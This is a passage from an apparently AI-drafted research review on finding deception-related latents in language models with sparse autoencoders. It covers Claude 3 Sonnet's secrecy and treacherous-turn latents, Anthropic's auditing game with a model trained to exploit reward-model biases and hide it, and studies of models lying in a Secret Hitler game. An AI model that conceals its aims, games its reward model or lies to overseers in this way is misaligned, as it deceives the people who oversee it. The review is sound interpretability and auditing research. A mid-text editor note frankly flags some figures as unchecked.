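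The immunology map has a cluster at the bottom, well away from everything else, about immunity in legal and social settings, such as immunity from prosecution. A researcher looking for latents about disease would have to discard these superficial neighbours, but they are easy to spot because "immunity" has two well-known meanings. Superficial neighbours of the inner-conflict latent are harder to spot. "Guilt", for instance, can mean a feeling or a verdict, and an auditor may not be able to tell from the label alone which one a latent responds to.

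Neighbourhoods are even easier to check when the seed latent represents something concrete. The latents near the Golden Gate Bridge latent include ones for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco. Latents for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and those for tourist attractions abroad, such as the Isle of Skye, are further still. Anthropic's announcement also lists the Golden State Warriors basketball team and Alfred Hitchcock's film *Vertigo*, which is set in the city. The order of the places fits their distances on a map, which is the best evidence in the paper that closeness in decoder space follows relatedness. It is weaker evidence about concepts like dishonesty, whose relatedness can't be checked against a map.

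### How splitting fills a neighbourhood

The number of close neighbours a seed has depends on the dictionary as well as the concept. The 1M dictionary had one San Francisco latent, the 4M dictionary had two, and the 34M dictionary had eleven, each more specific than the original.

These numbers are close to the growth in live latents, of which the 4M dictionary has about 2.7 times as many as the 1M dictionary, and the 34M dictionary about 11.4 times as many. One city is too little evidence for a rule, and Templeton and colleagues don't propose one. As a rough guide, though, an auditor who reads 20 neighbours in the 1M dictionary might have to read more than 200 in the 34M dictionary to cover the same range of ideas.

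The contents of a short list of neighbours therefore depend on the size of the dictionary. For one of the eleven San Francisco latents, the ten nearest neighbours could be the other ten. This list would be excellent for someone who wanted every aspect of San Francisco, but useless for finding what else the model connects with the city. In the smallest dictionary, almost all of the ten neighbours would have to be about something other than San Francisco.

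For a search about dishonesty, the auditor would probably want lists of neighbours from both the 1M and 34M dictionaries. Comparing 1M/284095 with the 34M dictionary might turn up narrower versions of inner conflict, perhaps including one for being torn between telling the truth and pleasing someone. The 1M dictionary would show, with less effort, which other subjects lie nearby. Precision scores from different dictionaries aren't directly comparable, because splitting can turn one relevant neighbour into several and raise the score without adding new information.

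Larger dictionaries also contain concepts that smaller ones lack. The 4M and 34M dictionaries had a group of earthquake latents near the Golden Gate Bridge latent. The 1M dictionary had no counterpart there, and its nearest latents didn't seem related to earthquakes.

### Which neighbours would help an auditor

The paper and Anthropic's two summaries name about eleven themes around the inner-conflict latent, none of which is lying, concealment or honesty. The dictionaries do contain latents for secrecy and for people deceiving others, but no published description of this neighbourhood mentions one.

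Under a looser criterion, five of the eleven would be worth testing. The most promising is conflicting allegiances. A company may tell its assistant to keep something from users, and the assistant could realistically mislead a user who asks about it. Logical inconsistencies are also worth testing, since Claude claimed to have forgotten the word even though it was still in the conversation. Reluctance and hesitation could accompany an evasive answer. Guilt is the weakest of the five, because people who write about their guilt are often being honest by confessing it.

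Breakups, catch-22s and trade-offs seem irrelevant to safety. The remaining themes are debatable, and a generous judge might count opposing principles as relevant because helpfulness and honesty can conflict. The hit rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to more than half. This range covers only the handful of themes that the researchers and Anthropic chose to mention, so it is little help in estimating precision at k, which requires the full ranked list.

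I suspect the poor result on the strict criterion has a systematic cause. The latent interested the researchers because it was active just before a false statement. Its decoder vector reflects something like the idea of being torn, so a search from it returns other kinds of conflict. The search doesn't take into account that Claude was about to say something untrue. An auditor who picks a seed for its timing should expect neighbours that share its meaning, and should test separately whether any of them share its timing.

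That test would only require rerunning the forgetting prompt and checking whether a neighbour, such as the conflicting-allegiances latent, is active before the false reply. If it is, the original activation search could also have found it, and the neighbourhood search has only drawn attention to it. If it isn't, the latent might still matter on other prompts, but the auditor would need new examples of dishonesty to find out. Templeton and colleagues report no such test for any of the neighbours.

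"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports that looking at close decoder vectors "consistently surfaces features that share a related meaning or context", and the three neighbourhoods it describes fit that claim. Anthropic's announcement makes a weaker claim, that the organisation of concepts corresponds "at least somewhat" to human ideas of similarity. Neither gives a hit rate. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, picked out the regions of interest on the maps, and the paper describes no blind judging and no random latents mixed in for comparison. It also doesn't compare the neighbours with what keyword or activation search would have found. Mowshowitz raised a similar worry about the whole study, asking how far its examples were a demonstration and how far they were typical results.

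Chance matches are the least serious of these problems. The paper doesn't give the cosines of the neighbours it describes, and Anthropic has not disclosed the size of the model. But if the residual stream had 4,096 dimensions and all three dictionaries held random directions, the best match for one seed would have a cosine of only about 0.09, and more dimensions would lower it further. Random directions also wouldn't produce a map that runs from vaccines to antibodies. It is still unknown whether the relationships are the ones an auditor needs.

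In the paper's abstract, Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they lack rigorous methods for checking whether their latents faithfully capture the model's computations. The openness-and-honesty latent, 1M/560566, could have provided a direct check of neighbourhood search, but the paper doesn't give its rank among the inner-conflict latent's neighbours. The two latents are in the same dictionary, and forcing either one made Claude tell the truth. If the honesty latent ranked in the top 20, an auditor who started from inner conflict would have found it without having to think of honesty, but if it ranked 200,000th, the auditor would have missed it.

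## How secrecy and deception latents were found in Claude 3 Sonnet

The inner-conflict latent is only indirectly related to dishonesty. The same dictionaries also contain latents for secrecy, trickery and pretence, which are closer to what an auditor wants. Templeton and colleagues describe how they searched for latents like these. Neighbourhood search was one of their methods, but they don't link it to any of the deception latents they found.

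### Four search routes

The researchers mainly searched for latents by running targeted prompts through the model. In the simplest version, they wrote one prompt about a concept and looked at the latents that were most active on a chosen token. On "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five were latents for the bridge itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the names of specific bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu. Labels let the researchers understand a list like this quickly, and they report that labels made all their search methods much more effective.

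The researchers then used sets of positive and negative prompts to filter out latents for syntax and punctuation. They sometimes had Claude write the prompts, for instance by asking it for examples of AIs pretending to be good. In one case they also trained a classifier on a small collection of secure and vulnerable programs to see which latents distinguished the two.

Prompt sets can reveal latents that nobody would think to look for. The researchers asked Claude questions about itself, such as "How do you feel?", and excluded latents that were also active for questions about the weather. The twelve latents they list include one for people who answer "I'm fine" insincerely, but also some for quotation marks and for words like "never", so the filter didn't exclude all the irrelevant latents.

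The third method was to inspect the nearest neighbours of a known latent. Templeton and colleagues write that this uncovered "some interesting features", but they don't say which. For examples, they refer readers to the neighbourhoods of the Golden Gate Bridge, immunology and inner-conflict latents, and none of the neighbours they name there is among their safety-relevant latents.

Attribution comes last, but the researchers praise it more strongly, calling it essential for finding the latents that contribute to an answer. In one test, Claude had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The latent for Bryant's team, the Los Angeles Lakers, was only the 70th most active on the prompt, and the California latent was the 97th, so a search by activity could easily have missed both. The researchers switched latents off one at a time to find the ten that mattered most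 for the answer "Sacramento". Those ten included eight of the ten latents with the highest attribution, but only three of the ten most active.

Attribution also led to a safety-relevant latent for harm in general, which is active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs and violence. It had the highest attribution of any latent for the word "cannot" in Claude's refusal to tell a user how to make methamphetamine.

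The paper credits eight people with finding the safety-relevant latents, and neither of the two people who developed the neighbour search is among them. Three of the eight, Jack Lindsey, Monte MacDiarmid and Joshua Batson, had worked on the prompt or attribution methods. This is further evidence about how much the neighbour search contributed, but it is only circumstantial, because any of the eight could have used a colleague's tool.

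### The secrecy latent

Latent 1M/268551 represents secrecy or discreetness. Its published examples include a black-ops team, blood that must flow "only in the shadows", companies under secret court orders, and a man who could have helped a synagogue under a pseudonym. Some of these may involve no deceit, since a donor who withholds their name isn't necessarily lying.

When the researchers steered the model by forcing the latent to five times its maximum activation, Claude wrote a plan to lie to the user and keep a secret. The plan appeared in a scratchpad, where the model writes out its reasoning before it replies.

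This kind of steering is crude because the researchers apply it at every token, while a latent like this one is normally inactive on almost all of them. In *I am the Golden Gate Bridge* (2024), Mowshowitz compared Claude's scratchpad reasoning to a voice-over for a very slow audience. A model that conceals something without being steered may leave no such commentary.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, set two conditions for calling a latent interpretable. It must activate reliably when the input contains the concept, and changing it must change that concept in the output. The steering result is some evidence that the secrecy latent meets the second condition.

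The published examples are weaker evidence for the first condition, that the latent is active when a text involves secrecy, because they come from the 20 texts on which the latent was most active. They show that secrecy is present when the latent is very active, but the latent could be inactive on many other texts about secrecy. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they found the first condition harder to measure. It may also matter more to an auditor, because a monitor that relies on the latent would miss any concealment that doesn't activate it.

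Ronge and colleagues also repeated the main experiments with open sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B. They reproduced basic steering, but the results were sensitive to the layer, the steering strength and the context. A single scratchpad example is therefore a poor guide to how the secrecy latent would behave on other prompts.

### Directions built from a few examples

An auditor with a few example texts could skip the dictionary and build a direction straight from the model's activations. Templeton and colleagues compared the two approaches on seven concepts. For each concept, they took one or two texts that contained it and one or two that didn't, and calculated

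v = (mean of x on texts with the concept) − (mean of x on texts without it)

Here x is the list of middle-layer activations on the last token of a text. The researchers then added multiples of v to the model's activations, adjusting the multiple by hand to find one that had an effect without producing nonsense.

The latents steered the model usefully in all seven cases, and the built directions did so in two, gender bias and agreement. Only the latents worked for secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine.

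The latents scored perfectly because the researchers picked only concepts for which steering with the latent had already worked. The built directions' score of two out of seven is more informative, but it applies only to directions built from very few texts. Two texts that differ in secrecy also differ in many other ways, and v includes all those differences. Suppose secrecy contributes a length of 1 to the difference and everything else contributes a length of 3, perpendicular to it. The cosine between v and the secrecy direction is then 1/√(1 + 9) = 0.32. If the other differences are unrelated from pair to pair, averaging over 100 pairs shrinks them to about 3/√100 = 0.3, and the cosine rises to 1/√(1 + 0.09) = 0.96. Templeton and colleagues accept that built directions may work as well as latents, or better, with more examples.

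For these cases, the researchers chose only latents they could find quickly from one or two examples, usually the same examples that had first led them to the latent. The secrecy latent was therefore easy to find by activation search, which is probably how the team found it. Neighbourhood search adds little when one well-chosen sentence is enough, and is more useful when an auditor wouldn't know what sentence to write.

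### Keyword search on the published labels

The paper's appendix lists 90 latents that may be relevant to safety. Claude wrote most of the labels, and the researchers wrote the rest by hand. The ten latents listed under "Deception and social manipulation" provide a small test of keyword search. Later audits test deception labels more thoroughly, but these ten show how much keyword search depends on wording.

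| Latent | Label, shortened in places | Matching word |
|---|---|---|
| 34M/31338952 | References to entities that are deceived | deceive |
| 34M/25989927 | People fooling, tricking, or deceiving others | deceive |
| 34M/20985499 | People misleading others, or institutions misleading the public | mislead |
| 34M/23320237 | People pretending to do things or lying about what they have done | pretend, lying |
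| 34M/24580545 | Biding time, laying low, or pretending until the right moment | pretend |
| 34M/25694321 | Getting close to someone for some ulterior motive | none |
| 1M/705666 | Seeming benign but being dangerous underneath | none |
| 34M/29589962 | People exposing their true goals after a triggering event | none |
| 34M/19922975 | Expressions of empathy or relating to someone else's experience | none |
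| 34M/12576250 | Text expressing an opinion, argument or stance | none |

An exact search for "deception" matches none of the ten labels. Two contain a form of "deceive", and three more match "mislead", "lying" or "pretend".

Two of the five latents that keyword search misses, those for empathy and for opinions, don't seem to be about deception. The main text of "Scaling Monosemanticity" presents the empathy latent as an example of sycophancy. Without those two, keyword search finds five of eight. It misses the latents for ulterior motives, for hidden danger and for people who reveal their true goals. These could easily be the most important ones for an auditor worried about a model that behaves well until it has the upper hand.

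The test underrates searching by label, because a search by meaning would probably connect "ulterior motive" with deception even though the words differ. But it also overstates how well keyword search works, because "mislead" and "pretend" are much easier to think of after reading the labels. The four words match nothing else among the 90 labels, so the search looks more precise than it would be in practice. If only one in 10,000 of the 34M dictionary's live latents had a label with one of these words, the auditor would have nearly 1,200 latents to read.

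A latent can also have more than one label. Templeton and colleagues call 34M/29589962 "Treacherous turns" in the main text and "People exposing their true goals after a triggering event" in the appendix. The two labels have no words in common, so a search of the appendix labels for "treacherous" would miss this latent. Both labels fit the example texts, which include a company buying another by bait and switch and a platform bringing in advertising once it has become dominant.

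Even the count of five depends on which label is used for 34M/24580545. Its label in the main text is "Biding time / hiding strength", which doesn't contain "pretend", so searching for the four words would find only four of the ten.

An advantage of neighbourhood search is that a latent's decoder vector doesn't depend on its label. An auditor who judges the neighbours by their labels will lose much of this advantage.

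### From one deception latent to the others

Suppose an auditor had found only 34M/25989927, the latent for fooling, tricking or deceiving others. The latents for misleading people and for pretending have similar meanings and come from the same large dictionary, so they could well be near neighbours that split from a broader idea of deceit. The latent for ulterior motives might also be close by, and finding it would clearly improve on the four-word search. The auditor would also have to search the 1M dictionary to have any chance of finding 1M/705666, the latent for hidden danger.

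But the ten latents might not all lie in one neighbourhood. Tricking people is related to pretending, pretending to biding one's time, and biding one's time to revealing one's true goals. If each consecutive pair of latents has a cosine similarity of 0.6 and the latents have nothing else in common, the first and last have a cosine similarity of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.22. Many other latents could be closer to the seed than that.

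The paper gives no cosine or rank for any pair of the ten latents, and listing them under one heading shows only that the researchers saw a common theme. An auditor with the decoder vectors could check whether the other eight latents from the 34M dictionary are near the seed by looking up their ranks. If the ranking were random, the expected number in the seed's top 100 would be 8 × 100 / 11.7 million, or about 0.00007, so even one would be far more than chance predicts.

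The list also can't be used to measure precision, because it is incomplete and a neighbour missing from it could still be a good find. It omits the secrecy latent and a latent for influence and manipulation (34M/21750411), although the main text presents both alongside the latents for treacherous turns and biding time.

This gap led to a disagreement soon after the paper came out. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) counted 22 latents from the 1M dictionary in the appendix, found related latents from the 34M dictionary for only 7 of them, and concluded that sparse autoencoders don't find a consistent set of latents. A commenter replied that the list wasn't exhaustive. The commenter was 80% confident that Anthropic's map of decoder space would turn up at least some of the missing counterparts. This was in effect a proposal for a neighbourhood search, though the commenter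 thought outsiders couldn't run it without Anthropic's help.

The post then raises the question of how the researchers found the latents, since some looked like matched pairs. Neighbourhood search would produce such pairs, but so would a prompt that activates both latents. If the researchers found the latent for misleading people by looking near the one for tricking them, a neighbourhood search that recovered it would only repeat their steps. A fair test of neighbourhood search therefore needs target latents found without using neighbours.

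Recovering all ten might also be less useful than it sounds. Ronge and colleagues had difficulty telling thematically similar latents apart, and they note that nothing in a sparse autoencoder limits how similar two latents can be. An auditor who used "deceiving others" to find "misleading others" would have a longer list but might not have learned anything new about the model, because the two are nearly synonyms.

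### What a deception latent is evidence of

A latent for lying shows only that a model represents the concept of lying. Templeton and colleagues warn that this is different from being able to lie or actually lying. In *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*, Mowshowitz thought the paper's repeated warnings about this were unnecessary, though he could see why the researchers included them.

Steering adds some evidence about capability. Anthropic says its sycophancy latent doesn't mean Claude will be sycophantic, "merely that it could be". Similarly, Claude can produce a plan to lie when researchers steer it strongly enough with the secrecy latent, but this doesn't show how often it would do so without steering.

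To learn whether a model actually lies, an auditor has to check when these latents are active in normal use, and even then the reason may be harmless. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for dangerous AI might be active while a model explains that its developers trained it to be harmless. They also warn that a dictionary could divide the concepts related to dishonesty differently, which might change some of their results. The number of deception latents near a seed therefore doesn't measure how deceptive a model is, since a larger dictionary could contain more of them for the same model.

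## The 2025 auditing game in which one team searched by neighbours

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published by Anthropic in March 2025, describes a game in which four teams investigated a model that other researchers had secretly trained to misbehave. Team 2, which found the right answer, used neighbourhood search during its investigation. Because the organisers knew the answer, we can ask whether the neighbours brought the team closer to it. The Claude 3 Sonnet work had no known answer of this kind, so nobody could say whether a neighbour was the right one to find.

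### What the model was hiding

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of human judges. A chatbot that has information about the reward model's mistakes could learn to exploit them by giving answers that score well but that users don't want.

The organisers built a chatbot like this from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. They first trained the model on made-up documents about a fictional Oxford study of these biases, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). They then trained it to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal this. The model also began to exploit the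 other five, which is good evidence that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models and not just 47 separate habits.

The teams, who knew none of this, had to explain why the model behaved oddly and list the behaviours with the same cause. An auditor who chatted with the model might notice chocolate in a sushi recipe, ask about it, and be told that it adds depth of flavour. The successful teams made their breakthrough when they found the made-up documents, which revealed both the cause and the full list of biases.

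### Team 2's route

Team 2 started from a latent that was active when the model abruptly changed topic to show one of its trained quirks. The team then inspected latents with nearby decoder vectors, many of which were active in similar contexts. One neighbour tended to activate on bracketed text. Its examples included training samples with tags that the organisers had meant to remove.

The tags suggested new ways to prompt the model, which the team used to learn more about its behaviour. Finally, they wrote a prompt listing the quirks and looked at which latents it activated. The eighth most active latent was for reward-model biases, and its examples led the team to the made-up documents.

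| Step | Search method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find a seed | Activation | A latent for abrupt changes of topic |
| Look around the seed | Neighbours | Similar latents, including one for bracketed text |
| Read that latent's examples | None | Leftover training tags |
| Prompt the model using the clue | None | More evidence about the quirks |
| List the quirks in a prompt | Activation | The reward-model-bias latent, ranked eighth |

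Team 2 got a clue from neighbourhood search midway through the investigation, but found the decisive latent by activation search. Its success therefore doesn't show that this latent was close to the seed in decoder space. If the latent was far down the list of the seed's neighbours, an auditor who relied on that list alone could have read for days without reaching it.

### How much the neighbours contributed

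The scores introduced earlier handle the bracketed-text latent poorly. Under a strict criterion, such as "responds to the exploitation of reward models", it would be a superficial neighbour because brackets are formatting, and a blind judge would probably have marked it as a miss. But it was the neighbour that advanced the investigation, because its example texts contained something the auditors hadn't known to look for.

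Neighbourhood search therefore has a use that precision at k doesn't measure. A latent can help auditors find relevant training data even when its meaning has little to do with the problem. This only works if auditors can see the examples on which the latent is active, and it works best when those examples come from the audited model's own training data. A public browser that shows ordinary web text could have included the same bracket latent without showing the tags.

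The tags were also rare. They appeared in 44 of 70,000 samples, or about 0.06%. An auditor reading samples at random would need to read about 1,100 to have an even chance of seeing one:

n ≈ ln 2 / (44 / 70,000) ≈ 1,100

Reading a few dozen neighbours is much less work than reading samples at random, but random reading is a weak baseline. An auditor who thought to search the samples for unusual tags could have found all 44 in seconds, so the benefit of the neighbours was that the team didn't have to think of that search.

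The tags were an accident, and the bracket latent would have revealed nothing if the developer had cleaned the data properly. It is less clear whether the team would have failed without the tags, because the final prompt needed only a list of quirks, which auditors can collect by talking to the model. The neighbour step may have made the list longer or the team more confident in it, but the same prompt might have worked several hours earlier.

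### The other three teams

The teams had different access to the model and its data, and their costs varied widely.

| Team | Access | Route | Elapsed hours | Researcher-hours | Solved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data and SAEs | Activation search | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Weights, data and SAEs | Activation, neighbours, prompting, activation | 11 | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Data, but no SAEs | Other methods | – | – | Yes |
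| 4 | Neither weights nor data | Conversation with the model | – | – | No |

Team 1 ran a prompt describing an AI model with potentially concerning behaviours. One auditor then spent an hour and a half reading through almost 200 of the latents the prompt activated before reaching one for reward-model biases.

Team 2 used about twenty times as many researcher-hours as Team 1. That total covers everything the team did, including its conversations with the model, and Team 1 was lucky to try a good prompt early, so it would be unfair to blame neighbourhood search for the difference. But the neighbour step wasn't necessary, since Team 1 reached the same kind of latent from a single sentence. An auditor told only to look for concerning behaviour could plausibly have written that sentence.

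Team 3 succeeded without any latents, which weakens the case further. Access to the training data seems to have mattered more. Team 4, the only team without it, failed, and the other three all won by finding the made-up documents in that data.

### Searching the documents directly

After the game, the organisers tried semantic search to see whether Team 1 had needed a sparse autoencoder. Semantic search ranks the training documents by how close their meaning is to a query. It resembles keyword search on labels, but it searches the documents instead and uses neither the latents nor the audited model.

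Semantic search also found the made-up documents when given Team 1's prompt as the query. This undercut the most exciting interpretation of the result, that the latents had exposed information the model had learned but withheld. The prompt and the documents were both about an AI behaving in unintended ways, so the latent may simply have responded to that subject.

The organisers replied with cases where the two methods give different results. Suppose the model puts chocolate in an omelette and the auditor uses the recipe as a query. Semantic search returns other recipes, but the latents active while the model writes the recipe include some for reward-model biases as well as some for cooking. The organisers also changed the activity of the bias latents and found that these latents helped cause the chocolate to appear.

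This is a good defence of sparse autoencoders, since a recipe and a paper about reward models have almost nothing in common on the surface. It is a weaker defence of neighbourhood search, because the auditor in the omelette example finds the latent by its activity at the right moment, which is activation search again. A neighbour search starting from a chocolate latent might well return latents for cocoa, desserts and cafés.

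The follow-up study covered eight auditing techniques but did not test neighbourhood search separately. Team 2's experience is therefore the game's only evidence on the method.

### When AI agents replayed the game

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) avoids this problem by giving the same model to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. An agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved the game in 13% of runs. Agents tended to fixate on early hypotheses, but when the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

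Some of that gain may come from having more attempts. If four independent agents each had a 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed 1 − 0.87⁴ = 43% of the time. The researchers also developed their agents on this same game, so their success rates may be lower on an unfamiliar model. They found that interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning, which fits the human teams' experience.

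The usefulness of the interpretability tools depended on the dictionary's training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the earlier agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the made-up documents but failed with one trained without them. In their own replay, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a dictionary only on generic text, and it didn't reliably improve the agents' success in any configuration. The agents found latents for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them.

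This is a serious problem for neighbourhood search, which can't return a latent that the dictionary lacks. The auditor could still use the search to collect quirks, moving from a chocolate latent to latents for other odd additions to an answer, but finding more quirks wouldn't explain them.

Searching the documents also worked well in the replay. Agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the made-up documents, often searched for something like "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost at once. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse because they assumed the problem had started there and focused on it. Extra material can distract an auditor, and a list of intriguing neighbouring latents could easily do the same.

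### What one success can show

Team 2's result shows that neighbourhood search can contribute to a real investigation by people who don't know the answer. The maps of Claude 3 Sonnet hadn't shown this, because nobody had used them to solve anything. But the result is weak evidence about how often the method helps. One success in one attempt is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%, and it isn't clear that the neighbours caused this success.

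The game was also unusually favourable to methods that lead back to training data, because three of the teams could read documents that described the model's hidden aim. A model that picked up a bad aim gradually, through rewards, might have no such documents, and a latent's examples would then reveal much less about the aim. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* describes a public replication built on Llama 3.3 70B, which lets researchers outside Anthropic repeat the exercise.

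Success in one game may not carry over to other tasks either. Anthropic later tested whether interpretability tools helped an agent predict which features of a prompt drive a model's behaviour. The tools helped in some cases, but this was offset by others where their output missed the relevant information or misled the agent. The output usually described both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but almost never included the causal link between them. Neighbour lists have the same gap, since they can put a latent for changing the subject beside one for brackets, but the auditor still has to work out why the model changes the subject.

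AI agents make a controlled test practical. Researchers could give half the agents a neighbour-search tool and keep everything else the same. If the tool doubled the success rate from 13% to 26%, they would need roughly 140 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They should use cleaned training data so that no agent can succeed by happening to find a leftover tag.

---

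*Note to the editor, not part of the section: I did not use S2. The researcher's note says the tool refused that paper as "not to be used", under any address, and nothing I was given clears this copy. The details of Team 2's route, the hours and the 44 of 70,000 figure come from your brief and are unchecked against a source. The section is shorter than you asked for as a result. If the refusal does not cover this copy, I can check those figures and expand the account of the teams.*

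## What keyword and activation search find and miss in later audits

Since the 2025 auditing game, several researchers have tested keyword search and activation search, the two methods neighbourhood search must improve on. Latents whose labels mentioned deception mostly stayed inactive while models lied. Comparing a model's activity on matched texts worked better but often picked out wording or topic instead of dishonesty. None reports searching by decoder neighbours, though their results often show whether it could have helped.

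### Deception labels in a lying game

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents labelled as deception activate when a model lies. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which one of two secret teams tries to get its hidden leader elected. Each model received a made-up record of the first five rounds and most of the sixth, in which it was the Fascist leader and a candidate for president. Two other players then asked it whether it was Liberal or Fascist. The rules forbade lying, but nobody enforced them.

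All 38 models lied at least once, though Grok 3 lied in only two of ten trials. Some models had only two trials, and none had more than 30. The prompt told the models to play ruthlessly to win, so the game is weak evidence of how often they would lie without that pressure. But testing deception latents requires unmistakable lies, and the game produces them.

The researchers chose latents by searching a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 latents for labels related to words such as "deception", "dishonesty", "manipulation" and "falsehood".

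| Latent | Label | During most of the lies |
|---|---|---|
| 5665 | Secrecy in interactions | Active |
| 14971 | Deception and betrayal | Inactive |
| 1741 | Falsehoods in political speech | Inactive |
| 6442 | Deception and manipulation | Inactive |
| 10248 | Misinformation in news contexts | Inactive |

The four inactive latents also stayed mostly inactive on selected examples of a simulated stock trader hiding its insider trading. But in an appendix, DeLeeuw and colleagues describe 14971 and 1741, along with 5665, as "consistently flagged", and they don't explain how this fits the main result. They also give no activation rates, so their finding is best treated as a pilot result.

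Even the secrecy latent may not have detected the lie. The game's prompt is full of hidden roles and secret loyalties, which could activate a secrecy latent regardless of what the model says. A simple control would be to assign the model to the Liberal team and have it give the same speech. "I am a Liberal" would then be true, so a latent that tracks lying should be less active. The researchers report no such control, though they recommend more control conditions for future work.

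It isn't surprising that the other latents were inactive. The texts used to label a latent as deception-related are often about deception, but a competent lie reads like an honest statement, so it contains little that would activate such a latent.

A neighbourhood search from latent 14971 would probably return more latents about betrayal and trickery, which could be just as inactive. Latent 5665 is a better seed because it was at least active at the right time, and a badly labelled latent for hiding one's own role might be close to it. An auditor could list the 20 nearest neighbours of 5665 and run the game with both role assignments to see which are active only when the statement is false. If none are, any latent that tracks the lie is probably too far from 5665 to appear in a short list.

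### Trying to steer the lies away

DeLeeuw and colleagues also steered more than 100 hand-picked latents in Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B, using a version of the game with snails and slugs. The model kept falsely claiming to be a snail whether they set the latent for "tactical deception and misdirection methods" to its minimum or its maximum. They could, however, stop the model from mentioning bananas by steering a latent for bananas.

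They found three exceptions. Suppressing three latents at once occasionally stopped the lying, but made the text much less coherent. Raising a latent for people being deceived made the model lie on prompts where it was normally honest. Raising a latent labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty admissions that resembled public apologies.

The last of these is hard to find with either keyword search or neighbourhood search. Nobody looking for deception would search for linking words, and a latent for them is unlikely to be near a deception seed. An auditor who thought to run public apologies through the model might find it.

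The result with three latents bears more directly on neighbourhood search, since close neighbours are natural candidates for suppressing together. The difficulty is that pushes in similar directions add up. Three perpendicular pushes of length 1 have a combined length of √3 = 1.73. If each pair has a cosine of 0.5, the combined length is

√(3 + 6 × 0.5) = 2.45

Three close neighbours therefore disturb the model more than three unrelated latents at the same settings, so a fair comparison with random latents has to match the length of the combined push. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't name the three latents or report such a comparison, so the lying may have stopped because the model could no longer play the game.

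### Activation search without labels

In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues ignored the labels and compared activations directly. They gave a Llama 70B model 149 prompts that offered a chance to trade on inside information. They sorted the responses into those that made the trade, those that found a trade but didn't make it, and refusals, which included everything else. They then ranked latents by the difference between their average activations on the first and last groups:

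|mean when the model traded − mean when it refused|

The two groups separated visibly on two-dimensional plots, for dictionaries of both an 8B and a 70B Llama model. The researchers took this as a sign that the dictionaries capture something about ethical decisions. But the top latents in the 8B dictionary were labeled as quantity fields in structured data, securities market regulation, financial trading transactions and trade execution code. A response that places an order has to state a quantity, and a refusal doesn't, so the comparison may have detected the format of an order rather than the ethical decision.

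The ranking formula also favours latents with large values. A latent that averages 22 in one group and 20 in the other outranks one that averages 0.9 and 0.1, even if the first varies so much that its values in the two groups overlap almost completely. Dividing each difference in averages by the latent's standard deviation would help.

Neighbourhood search can't make up for a badly chosen contrast. A search starting from these four latents would probably return more latents about finance and data formats. It would be better to compare responses where the model makes the trade and tells the manager about the inside tip with responses where it makes the trade and hides the tip.

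### Answers that conceal and answers that confess

The public replication of the auditing-game model is a closer match. One of its training datasets has 3,573 prompts, each with one answer that conceals the model's aim of exploiting reward models and one that confesses it. An independent researcher ran these answers through the model, averaged the layer 50 activations over each answer, and passed each average through a public dictionary of 65,536 latents.

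With that many latents, testing each at the usual 5% level could produce about 3,300 false positives. The researcher therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests:

0.05 / 65,536 = 7.6 × 10⁻⁷

According to the write-up, 43 latents passed, and they were more active on the concealing answers. The exact count is questionable because one of the five latents listed as passing, 4028, has a p-value of 4.47 × 10⁻⁶, about six times the limit. The write-up also describes a paired test, while the published code treats the two sets of answers as independent. But the p-value for latent 6725 is about 5 × 10⁻³⁰, so at least some of the differences are real.

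They are also small. In the test that the code runs, a latent passes if its two averages differ by about

4.95 × √(2 / 3,573) = 0.12 standard deviations

If the activations followed a bell curve, a latent that barely passed would be more active on a random concealing answer than on a random confessing one about 53% of the time. For latent 6725, the figure would be about 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. A monitor that relied on just one of these latents would therefore be wrong very often, although combining them might work better.

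Some of the latents reflect ordinary wording. Latent 6725 activates on stock phrases in which a chatbot calls itself an AI language model, and latent 53054 activates on answers that praise the question and then avoid it. The researcher repeated the comparison on the original Llama model, which had not received the deceptive training.

| Latent | Difference in the deceptive model | Difference in the original model |
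|---|---|---|
| 33404 | 0.0168 | About 0 |
| 6725 | 0.0122 | 0.0015 |
| 53054 | 0.0398 | 0.0200 |
| 57634 (failed the correction) | 0.0171 | 0.0283 |

The differences in the original model must come from the text of the answers, since that model had no hidden aim. They account for about half of latent 53054's difference, and latent 57634 differed even more in the original model. Latent 33404 is the most interesting of the four because its difference appeared only after the deceptive training, but the researcher doesn't describe what it responds to.

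A second control used about 57,000 examples that contrasted exploiting the reward model with not exploiting it. The concealment latents showed no difference between the two, so they don't seem to respond to bad behaviour in general.

The effect also disappeared when the researcher averaged over whole conversations instead of just the answers. Dilution could explain much of this. If two conversations share their first 900 tokens out of 1,000, averaging over all 1,000 reduces a difference in the last 100 to a tenth of its size. If the researcher kept the published code's limit of 512 tokens, it would also have cut off the final answers in long conversations.

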